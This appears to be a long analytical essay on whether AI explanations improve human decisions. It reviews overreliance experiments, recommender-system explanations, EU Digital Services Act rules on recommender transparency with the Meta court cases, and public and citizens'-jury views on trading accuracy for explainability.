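Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers for two kinds of task. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, a task the AI got right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which the AI got right 65 per cent of the time. The comparison group saw each prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighting of the words or sentences that supported the prediction (for reviews) or a short written argument (for the LSAT). Workers earned 5 cents for each review they judged correctly or 30 cents for each correct LSAT answer, plus bonuses for high scores.

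People working alone judged 82 per cent of beer reviews correctly. People shown the AI's prediction and confidence got 89 per cent right, better than either people or the AI alone, and those also shown highlighted words got 88 per cent. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

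Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved people's performance by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this happened because most people could see those mistakes for themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to whether explanations improved their accuracy. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw explanations chosen by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate. When Bansal and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI, about 17 per cent of those judging reviews mentioned using the explanations to check it, compared with only 2 per cent of those answering LSAT questions.

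Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a more open approach, showing people the whole model. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated New York apartment prices using a simple pricing formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw how the formula worked, for instance that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula used either two features or eight.

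People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature formula's results, although following it would have made them more accurate. In the first experiment they also reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

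To test whether people caught errors, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. This happened again when the researchers divided all the prices by ten, bringing them closer to what most Americans pay.

In the third experiment, participants guessed every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared, perhaps because guessing first made them look at the apartment more carefully. In the fourth, the difference returned, except among participants who saw a line of red text saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers conclude that the visible formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. A deployed system could give such a warning only if another program recognised the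 unusual cases.

This result challenges the view that mechanistic understanding protects people from errors. A formula with two terms is about as easy to understand as a model can be, and people who understood it still missed a mistake that followed directly from it. But the researchers found the formula's weakness by reading it, so they knew what kind of apartment to invent. Understanding a model seems to help someone who is looking for its faults more than someone who is estimating a price.

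### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute such disappointing results to the effort of checking. In their account, a person who gets an AI's answer can do the task herself, check the answer, or accept it unchecked. Following a written argument for an LSAT answer takes about as much effort as working out the answer, so the argument gives her little reason to check. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking take much less effort than doing the task. In the general formula for an explanation's worth, this means a low *c* and a high *d*.

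The test used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which the participant could reach from the start. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. The mazes were small (10 squares by 10), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). The usual explanation was a line showing the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so a participant could catch every error by following it.

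The participants were American online workers, who usually received $4 for 20 minutes. In the first study, people with small and medium mazes solved 30 after a training phase, and the AI was wrong on six. People with large mazes solved half as many. The table gives the results of all five studies. They had 731 participants in total, which is less than the sum of the individual studies' counts because the second and third studies reused people from earlier ones for comparison.

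| Study | Participants | What varied | Result (estimate and 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the route | The route reduced overreliance in large mazes (1.74; 0.89 to 2.76), but not clearly in medium (0.92; −0.31 to 2.08) or small ones (0.16; −1.68 to 2.17) |
| 2 | 340 | Route drawn on the maze or written out in words | The drawn route led to less overreliance in medium (1.63; 0.56 to 2.78) and large mazes (1.63; 0.69 to 2.57) |
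| 3 | 286 | How obvious the AI's error was | Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct large maze, and whether people saw the route | Overreliance fell with the higher bonus (0.93; 0.41 to 1.46) and with the route (2.47; 1.72 to 3.36) |
| 5 | 76 | Pay for solving a maze with an explanation | People gave up 17 more credits for a route in medium mazes than in small ones (5 to 29), and 19 more for a drawn route than a written one (10 to 28) |

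Vasconcelos and colleagues do not name the scale of their estimates for the first four studies. It is probably log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, and it cannot be percentage points because one interval in the third study extends to 154. If the estimates are log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in a large maze were about 5.7 times as high without the route as with it, enough to raise overreliance from 15 per cent to 50 per cent. On the same reading, cutting the bonus from 50 cents to 1 cent multiplied the odds by about 2.5, while removing the route in that study multiplied them by about 12. Making answers easier to check therefore seems to have reduced overreliance more than a fiftyfold increase in the bonus did.

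The comparison between drawn and written routes is the best evidence for the theory. A list such as "left, up, right" contains the same information as a line on the maze, but it takes much more effort to follow. People with the written route accepted about as many wrong answers as people with no explanation. So the content of an explanation may matter less than how hard it is to compare with the case.

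The perfect score in the third study comes from only 15 people. By the reasoning used earlier for clean records, almost one person in five could still accept such errors even though none of these 15 did. Still, the result suggests that people will reject an answer when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

In the fifth study, participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which a participant valued the two options equally. Participants were willing to give up more credits for explanations that saved more effort. The extra amount they would give up for a drawn route was worth about 2 cents, and some of them may simply have wanted to finish sooner.

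Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the route to help in medium mazes too, but it did not clearly do so. Before turning to mazes, they had also run two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant words highlighted. They stopped both early because they saw no large effect. They attribute this to the task being too easy, since many participants skimmed even the five-paragraph passages for key words. That may be right, but so far their own experiments support the theory only in mazes.

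The theory accounts for the earlier results on the LSAT questions, where checking was laborious, and the beer reviews, which people could easily judge without help. It accounts less well for the apartment with three bathrooms. People missed that problem because they didn't think to look, though anyone who could see the formula could have spotted it in a few seconds.

If a line drawn through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the route is certainly right, so checking the explanation also checks the answer. Few explanations of deployed systems work this way. A loan officer can read in five seconds that a score depended mainly on income and existing debts, and still not know whether the borrower will repay. Making that list shorter or more attractive would make it easier to read, but would not make the score easier to check.

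### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such arguments help, using an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. The participants, students at an Israeli university, earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

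On LSAT questions the explanations helped a great deal. There were 20 students in each condition.

| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
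| Prediction and an explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone. They still corrected fewer than half of its errors, though correcting an error required choosing the right answer as well as rejecting the wrong one.

This is a much better result than Bansal and colleagues got on the same kind of question. ChatGPT-5's explanations also did better than expert ones taken from that experiment, so the quality of the writing may have mattered. A clear account of an argument's structure could help a student find the right answer even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. But with only ten questions, the evidence about errors comes from just four wrong explanations. If one or two of them contained an obvious slip,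 other wrong explanations might well be more convincing.

The results were different for visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing picture in a pattern. In one study, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a coloured map of the parts of the picture that had most affected another model's answer. The students' accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed until they saw the explanation, when it rose. A researcher who had measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanations improved their accuracy.

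In a second study of these puzzles, with 20 students in each condition, students who read the language model's explanations corrected 16 per cent of its wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent. The differences between the conditions were not quite large enough to rule out chance. The puzzles may resemble the written routes in the mazes, because readers have to translate words back into shapes before they can check anything. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but they also note that the puzzles and the LSAT questions came with different models, so the type of task may not be the only reason the results differed between the two.

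*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a result much closer to the older pattern. Language models wrote explanations that varied in how persuasive they were. The explanations did not meaningfully improve participants' accuracy or make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Participants relied on the AI more, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. They also took longer to decide.

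People may catch more errors when they are given something to check an answer against than when they are given an argument for it. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on language models' answers, while sources helped them reject more of the wrong ones. It also cites evidence that people get better at spotting flawed claims when they have to answer questions that make them reason about the model's output.

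So the older pattern mostly holds for explanations written by language models. The LSAT result is the main exception, and it is large enough to be worth repeating with more questions and people.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee, so careful participants earned no more than careless ones. The "high" bonus in the maze study was only 50 cents. That bonus reduced overreliance, but the penalties in Haduong and Smith's experiment hardly improved accuracy. The maze result suggests that a doctor or loan officer with far more to lose might be even more careful, but neither result shows how people behave when a mistake could make someone lose their home.

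The AI in the maze studies was also wrong far more often than most systems that people use at work, about once in five answers. If each check takes 30 seconds, a person who checks every answer finds an error about every two and a half minutes. With a system that is wrong once in a hundred answers, she finds one about every 50 minutes. Under Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory, people should check the more accurate system less and accept a larger share of its errors. An explanation that halved overreliance in the laboratory might have little effect on someone who has seen only correct answers all morning.

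The participants were mostly laypeople or students who used a system for less than an hour. An experienced doctor may notice things in an explanation that these participants would miss, but she has less time to read it. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that someone had validated the tool in clinical use. Experimenters also showed participants the explanation, whereas many people at work would never open it.

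An owner can get better evidence by testing its own staff. A bank could mix old applications with known outcomes, including some the system scored wrongly, into its loan officers' usual work. It would show the explanations to only half of the officers. With 20 officers in each group and five wrong scores per officer, each group would make 100 decisions on wrong scores. That is about enough to detect a large fall in overreliance, provided each officer's five decisions are not too similar.

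## Recommender systems: why few users ask for an explanation

Someone who uses a music service can tell within a minute whether she likes a song it suggested, and no expert can correct her on that. She doesn't need an experiment to find out, whereas a bank has to mix old applications into its officers' work to learn whether they catch wrong scores.

A recommender system predicts what a person will like or choose from what she and other people have done before. One common method, collaborative filtering, looks for people with similar tastes. Suppose two earlier viewers gave a film 5 stars and 2 stars, and that their past ratings give them similarity scores of 0.9 and 0.3 with a new viewer. The system can predict her rating by averaging theirs, with more weight on the more similar person:

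*(0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 4.25*

Other systems compare the items themselves and suggest films that share a director or genre with ones the user enjoyed. Large services usually learn less from star ratings than from behaviour, such as what people click, buy or watch to the end.

After 50 suggestions, a viewer can judge a film service by her own record of how often it suits her, and every case in that record matters to her. If the service gets worse, she will notice. Her record has one large gap, though, because she never finds out about the good films the service did not suggest.

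### How often people want an explanation

Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied everyday systems whose mistakes do the user little harm. They interviewed 21 people, who often understood the systems well enough without an explanation and tended to think that reading one would not be worth the trouble. This matches the earlier film calculation, in which 50p worth of reading prevented an average loss of 30p. Another 14 people then kept a diary for two weeks, and wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of their entries.

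With 14 participants, one or two curious people could account for much of that 7 per cent. The study also predates the short-video feeds that some people now watch for hours a day. The 7 per cent is a share of entries, not people. Someone who made five entries a day and wanted an explanation for 7 per cent of them would have wanted about five explanations in a fortnight. An explanation shown only on request could therefore be useful to almost everyone, even if hardly anyone is reading it at a given moment.

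Many services now offer such an explanation behind a link with a label like "Why am I seeing this?". There is little public data on how often people open these explanations, and even regulators lack good data on related controls. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the European Commission advertised for outside experts to help it understand how often people adjust their recommendations or switch to a feed that doesn't use their personal data.

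Low usage figures for explanation panels would be hard to interpret. People may leave a panel closed because they are satisfied with the recommendations, because they expect it to contain nothing useful, or because the company has made it hard to find in the menus.

People ask for more when the recommendations are news. *More Than Justifications* analysed 586 responses to open questions about news recommenders, and more than half of the participants were inclined to turn personalisation off. Their most common reasons were worries about bias or filter bubbles, where people see only views they already hold, and a preference for the same general news that everyone gets. Most also said that knowing the articles' sources mattered to their trust, and a news service can provide that information without explaining its algorithm. However, these are stated preferences, and many people who say they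 would change a setting never do.

### What an explanation is supposed to achieve

Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims for explanations. An explanation can show how the system works, let users tell the system it is wrong, raise their confidence in it, help them choose well, help them choose quickly, persuade them to try or buy something, or make the system more pleasant to use.

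These aims often conflict. Amazon's line that customers who bought one item also bought another gives a shopper a rough idea of how the system works, but it doesn't tell her whether she will like the item. Telling her that a film is a funny comedy may help her decide, even if the system never considered genre. A full list of a camera's features might improve her choice but would slow it down. The sharpest conflict is between persuading and helping, because an explanation that makes everyone want to see a film will also attract people who will hate it.

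Early research mostly measured persuasion. *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) used MovieLens, a film recommender. According to Tintarev and Masthoff, the study found that mentioning a viewer's favourite actor or actress was strongly persuasive, though responses varied widely. The researchers didn't check whether viewers who accepted the suggestion enjoyed the film. Bilgic and Mooney later made a similar check with books, and found that a bar chart of mostly favourable ratings tends to make people overestimate an item.

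Tintarev and Masthoff used the same method in four experiments. Participants read a short explanation and rated on a seven-point scale how much they expected to like an item. They then tried it, or read reviews of it, and rated it again. The less the rating changed, the better the explanation had prepared them. One group saw only a general statement, such as a film's place in a popularity ranking or a bar chart of customer reviews. A second group saw a few of the item's features, and a third saw the features they had earlier said mattered most to them.

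The table gives the results for cameras, which participants judged by reading Amazon reviews, and for short films, which they watched.

| | General statement | Standard features | Personalised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cameras (47 people)** | | | |
| Rating of the explanation (1 to 7) | 2.83 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Average change in the item's rating | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| First ratings that people declined to give | 23.9% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
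| **Short films (48 people)** | | | |
| Rating of the explanation (1 to 7) | 2.55 | 3.51 | 3.21 |
| Average change in the item's rating | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| First ratings that people declined to give | 28.9% | 7.0% | 11.4% |

With cameras, people preferred personalised explanations to standard ones but made worse predictions with them. Almost all participants who read about their favourite features felt able to judge the camera, but their first ratings were off by nearly two points on average. The standard explanation, which gave the type, brand and price, prepared people better for what the reviews said, even though only 8 per cent of participants in the personalised group had chosen that combination as the most important.

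Part of the difference may come from who declined to answer. People who saw the standard features could skip the hard cases, and one in six first ratings is missing from their average. A person who chooses the middle of the scale can be wrong by at most three points. If everyone who declined had been wrong by that much, the average errors would be about 1.45 for standard features and 1.90 for personalised ones, so the standard explanation would still do better. The averages would be equal only if everyone who declined had been wrong by the maximum of six points.

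The reviews are a weaker point in the experiment. About 88 per cent of the cameras' ratings were good, so an explanation could lead people to expect what reviewers wrote without giving them an accurate idea of what using the camera is like. Participants in all three groups also rated the cameras too low at first, so the personalised explanations misled people, but not by overselling the cameras.

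The evidence from films is less clear. In two experiments that used Amazon reviews, people again rated the personalised explanations higher and made slightly worse predictions with them, but only the higher ratings in the first experiment were statistically significant. When people watched the films, their preference for personalised explanations disappeared. Many of the explanations named actors whom participants had never heard of, or a cartoon's voice actors. Ratings changed least with the general statement, but more than a quarter of the first ratings for it were left blank, and many others were in the middle of the scale.

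The finding that personalised explanations please people but harm their decisions rests mainly on one experiment with cameras. There is better support for the more general point that an owner can't infer good decisions from satisfied users. Explanations were also useful in the film experiment, where participants declined to rate 36 per cent of the films from the title alone but only 16 per cent after reading even a simple explanation.

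Newer research also finds that people can understand a system better without trusting it more. In *Is explanation the cure?*, Wang (2026) tested explanations that covered both how a film recommender works and why it had chosen a particular film, for instance because the film was a 75 per cent fit with the user's profile. These improved people's understanding more than either kind of information alone. Trust rose modestly when the explanation was plain text, but not when Wang added illustrations. Eye-tracking showed that people who looked at an explanation for longer understood the system better but did not trust it more.

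Wang found that people who already knew more about AI, were more skilled with it and viewed it more positively learned the most from explanations of news recommendations. Those who had less of this knowledge, skill and goodwill generally learned little or nothing. A platform that relies on explanations to protect its users may therefore mostly protect the users who need protection least.

### What the owner gains and pays

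A service that explains its suggestions may sell more and please its customers. If it also lets them correct its mistakes, for example by saying that a pram was a gift, it gets better data for free. The owner has to weigh these gains against the cost of building and running the explanations, the space they take up on a small screen, and the risk that they reveal something unflattering.

The Dutch news service Blendle presents its articles in a ranked list, so an explanation has to account for an article's place relative to the others. In *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*, ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues (2018) developed a method for this and trained an additional neural network to run it efficiently in production. The owner of such a service would have to maintain and check a second model just to explain the first.

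*Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier project in which Blendle asked its readers whether they wanted explanations at all. The project included an A/B test, which gives different versions of a service to different users, to find out whether people opened more articles when Blendle told them why it had chosen those articles. That is sensible for a company to measure, but readers might open more articles either because the explanations help them find good ones or because they make dull ones sound interesting.

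The same problem affects the recommendations themselves. A system that learns from clicks can predict them accurately and still choose badly for its users. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two headlines. On the first, 200 people click and 20 are glad they did. On the second, 120 click and 90 are glad. A system that predicts clicks perfectly would rank the first headline higher, even though it disappoints 180 readers and the second disappoints 30.

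The owner and the user have different contracts in mind, in the sense used in the earlier discussion of trust. The owner may expect the system to keep people on the site, while the user expects it to find things she will value on reflection. A record of accurate click predictions gives the owner good reason to trust the system but is little evidence that the user should. An explanation such as "You clicked on similar headlines" would be true, but it would not help her much, because the problem is that the system chooses items by what she clicks on rather than by what she will value.

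Owners don't all want the same thing either. According to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), large news aggregators choose articles automatically to increase engagement, whereas traditional newspapers are more cautious and usually combine editors' choices with an algorithm's. A newspaper risks its reputation if its front page fills up with clickbait, while a social media company that sells advertising has more reason to maximise the time people spend on its platform. EDRi, a campaign group, argues in *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* that Meta steers people towards the personalised feeds on Facebook and Instagram because those feeds can carry the most advertising aimed at their interests and behaviour. EDRi is a partisan source, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

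### Where the stakes are higher

The argument that recommender systems don't need to explain their suggestions depends on the assumption that a bad one wastes an evening at most. That is a fair assumption about films, but companies use the same methods to recommend almost everything, including things where a bad suggestion could do more harm.

The simplest reason for higher stakes is a higher price. If a disappointing £400 camera wastes its whole price, and the other figures are the same as for the film, an explanation prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × £400 = £60, far more than the 50p cost of reading it. In earlier research, Tintarev and Masthoff found that people minded inaccurate explanations more when the item was expensive, especially if the explanation had made it sound better than it was.

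A buyer may also be unable to judge a product by trying it. A counterfeit phone charger can work perfectly until it starts a fire. In July 2026 the European Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods on its platform (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The failures in its risk assessment partly concerned the impact of its recommender and advertising systems, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026). A shopper needs someone to inspect the goods, because learning that similar customers had bought the charger would not make her any safer.

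Some of the losses fall on people who never see the recommendation. Suppose a shop's ranking moves one of two equally good kettles from the top of the list to the second page, and its sales fall from 50 to 10 per 1,000 shoppers. The shoppers lose nothing and have no reason to ask why, but the seller has a strong reason to ask because it has lost four fifths of its orders. EU law reflects this difference in interests. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a separate regulation on platforms and businesses contains rules on rankings solely to protect business users.

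News readers can tell whether an article interested them, but not what they missed. If a feed leaves out one side of an election campaign, readers may be satisfied with it even though the omission harms the electorate as a whole. An explanation is therefore worth more than the individual reader would pay for it, just as it was worth more than the bank would pay when the bank left out the refused applicant's losses. Wang similarly argues that news recommenders need more attention to bias and credibility than entertainment recommenders do.

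Small losses also add up. Suppose someone watches 200 short videos a day and regrets an average of 10 seconds on each. No single video is worth a complaint, but she loses about 33 minutes a day, or about 200 hours a year. Explaining each of the 200 recommendations would help her little, but a single explanation of how the feed works, or a weekly total of her viewing time, might change her habits.

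For children and vulnerable adults, the losses can go beyond wasted time. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described how the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more the feed recommends similar ones, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's preliminary view is that these "rabbit holes" can damage people's mental health. Trying out recommendations protects a film viewer from bad ones, but it makes the recommendations worse for a teenager in a rabbit hole, because the feed learns from her reactions.

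A feed can also carry financial risks, mainly from the advertisements between recommended posts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (early December 2026) concerns scam advertisements that appeared billions of times in the EU, some with AI-generated images of public figures recommending investments.

### What Article 27 requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains the main European rules on explaining recommendations. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a platform to set out the main parameters of its recommender system in plain language in its terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and what options people have to change them. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this applies to online platforms generally, and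 platforms must also disclose the parameters' relative importance. If there are several options, Article 27(3) requires a directly and easily accessible control that lets people choose between them at any time. Article 38 adds that the very largest platforms must offer at least one option without profiling, the use of personal data to predict a person's interests.

Article 27 requires a general account of the system, which a platform can give without explaining why a particular user saw a particular post. Few people read the terms and conditions where it appears, so it is probably more useful to researchers, journalists and regulators than to users. Control over their recommendations matters more to users, because they can use it without understanding the parameters.

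The control has also led to the most important court case so far. Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, but it was hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed after the user closed them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta. On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. According to Fabbri, the judges held that making people choose again every time they open an app leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. They ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and permanent for Dutch users.

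The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders on March 10 and dealt mostly with urgency and penalties. The lower court had set a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million, which Meta would have reached in 50 days. The appeal judges thought this too weak an incentive and doubled the maximum. But they rejected the complaint that a small downward arrow next to "For You" was too obscure a sign for a menu, because people often see the arrow used that way.

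Both judgments came from fast proceedings that give provisional relief. On appeal, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding of a breach, but told the court that it still disagreed and would contest the matter in full proceedings. In May 2026, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

The Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has done less with Article 27. In June 2025 it made a set of commitments from AliExpress binding, including plain-language information on how the site recommends products and an option concerning personalisation. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, objects that a "user-friendly option" cannot be measured, and wants platforms to disclose the specific data their recommenders use and how much weight each kind of data receives. Those details would tell an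 expert much more than a general description does, but would be of little use to most shoppers.

AliExpress's later fine was for illegal products, not for these promises. Matheson's *EU Commission finds platform's addictive design breaches DSA* reports that X was fined €120 million for deceptive design, an inadequate archive of advertisements and poor access to data for researchers. The Commission has looked at recommenders mainly for the harm they may do. Besides the TikTok finding of November 2026, it reached preliminary findings on addictive design against TikTok in February and Meta in July. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* (2026) lists highly personalised recommendations among the features at issue, along with endless scrolling and autoplay. Fabbri reports that, as of July 2026, the Commission had issued no official interpretation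 of Article 27(3).

Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control they now have, which Meta could answer from its own records. Meta introduced the lasting choice for most Dutch users on January 6, 2026, but about 4 per cent of Facebook and Instagram users could not see the change until at least mid-March, while Meta dealt with technical faults. If those users were a random sample, comparing how many people in each group chose the feed without profiling would show how much of the profiled feed's popularity came from preference and how much from the app repeatedly switching back to it.

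## Medical and credit decisions: when accuracy and explanation compete

A hospital choosing a program to read brain scans may find that the most accurate one is opaque, while one whose reasoning doctors can follow makes more mistakes. A bank may face the same choice between credit-scoring systems. Someone who dislikes a recommended film can pick another, but a patient can't undo a missed stroke, and a refused applicant may find that other lenders use the same score. Patients and applicants usually have no say in which program the hospital or bank buys. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public whether they would rather give up some accuracy or the explanation.

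### What people say they would choose

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first five, participants read short descriptions of uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the last two, they moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Negative numbers in the rows for these two studies mean a preference for accuracy.

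| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 170 (US) | Rate 20 uses of AI | Median of 4, whether the AI decided or only made a recommendation |
| 1B | 258 (US, representative) | Rate a similar list, with "understandable" in place of "explainable" | Average of 3.70; high-stakes uses scored 1.49 points above low-stakes ones, and uses with scarce resources 0.58 above the rest |
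| 1C | 246 (UK, representative) | Same as 1B | Average of 3.68; differences of 1.52 and 0.57 points |
| 2 | 84 (US) | Rate five uses, each with high or low stakes and scarcity | High stakes added 0.85 points and scarcity 0.49 |
| 3A | 261 (US, representative) | Rate the five uses for AI models that are right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time | Averages of at least 3.72 at every level, slightly lower for more accurate models |
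| 3B | 112 (US) | Choose between accuracy and explainability in all versions of the five uses | Average of −0.36; high stakes moved it by −0.42 and scarcity by −0.30 |
| 3C | 1,344 (US, representative) | Same choice, but each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity | Average of −0.32; high stakes moved it by −0.28 and scarcity by −0.15 |

Participants wanted explanations for most uses of AI when they didn't have to give anything up in return. Most gave parole reviews the top rating, while the median rating for organising pictures was 2. Nearly every use on the original list that involved scarce resources also had high stakes, so Nussberger and colleagues varied the two separately in the later studies. In the vaccine scenario, for instance, the flu could be mild or deadly and the vaccine plentiful or in short supply.

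When participants had to choose between accuracy and explanation, they preferred accuracy on average, and more strongly when stakes were high or resources were scarce. But the preference was mild. Based on the reported statistics, the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so a large minority probably leaned towards explanation. Nussberger and colleagues call the effects of stakes and scarcity in Study 3C extremely small. In a further experiment, where the descriptions didn't mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of scarcity was small enough to be due to chance.

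Higher stakes can make an explanation more valuable and still make accuracy the better choice, so it is not inconsistent to want explanations most in the cases where one is readiest to give them up. In the earlier choice between an explainable system that errs 3 per cent of the time and an opaque one that errs 1 per cent, the extra accuracy is worth 2 per cent of the loss from an error. Suppose a person values an explanation at £5 for its own sake, plus 1 per cent of the possible loss because it might help her catch an error. If an error costs £100, the explanation is worth £6 and the extra accuracy £2. If an error costs £10,000, the explanation is worth £105 and the extra accuracy £200. As before, risk aversion would strengthen the case for accuracy.

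The slider probably biased answers towards accuracy. One end was an AI that was "not at all accurate", which nobody would want to use, and the instructions defined accuracy in terms of avoiding mistakes, which the researchers say may have made it more attractive. The five uses, which did not include diagnosis or loans, were vaccine allocation, sending rescuers after a hurricane, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights.

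### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a policy question for several days and then vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries of 18 people that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each spent five days on whether AI systems should be explainable even if that makes them less accurate. The organisers chose jurors who roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and paid each juror £500.

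The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and judging whether an offender would reoffend. For each use, they chose between three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation. The second was as accurate as an expert and showed which factors mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

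| Votes of the 36 jurors | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, below expert accuracy | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, expert accuracy | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, above expert accuracy | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| **Thought an explanation very or fairly important for the individual** | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

The juries agreed closely except on recruitment, where Manchester split evenly among the three systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. With only 36 jurors, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 31 votes for the opaque system in stroke care and 8 in criminal justice is too large to dismiss.

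However, the jurors' health witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems, such as staff from a recruitment agency. The patient's account may well have made accuracy seem more urgent. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, and real systems may differ much less in accuracy.

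Doctors may see the matter differently from patients. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, though the survey didn't ask them to give up any accuracy for it. Physicians also have their own reason to want explanations, since they have to answer for the decision and discuss it with the patient.

### What an affected person can do with an explanation

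The jurors' reasons suggest that they considered what the affected person could do with an explanation. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, and knowing how the program read her scan would not help her get it. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use feedback to improve her chances next time, though a partial explanation might not be enough. One group pointed out that a candidate might learn that she had not met all the essential criteria but not which one she had missed.

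Jurors also wanted explanations so that people could find and challenge unfair treatment, particularly in criminal justice. They worried less about bias in the health scenarios, though one juror noted that transplant data come from patients who were well enough to have the operation, so a system trained on them might favour healthier people. This matters most to patients the system passes over. The lottery comparison fits a patient who gets the kidney, but a patient left on the waiting list is in much the same position as the rejected job applicant.

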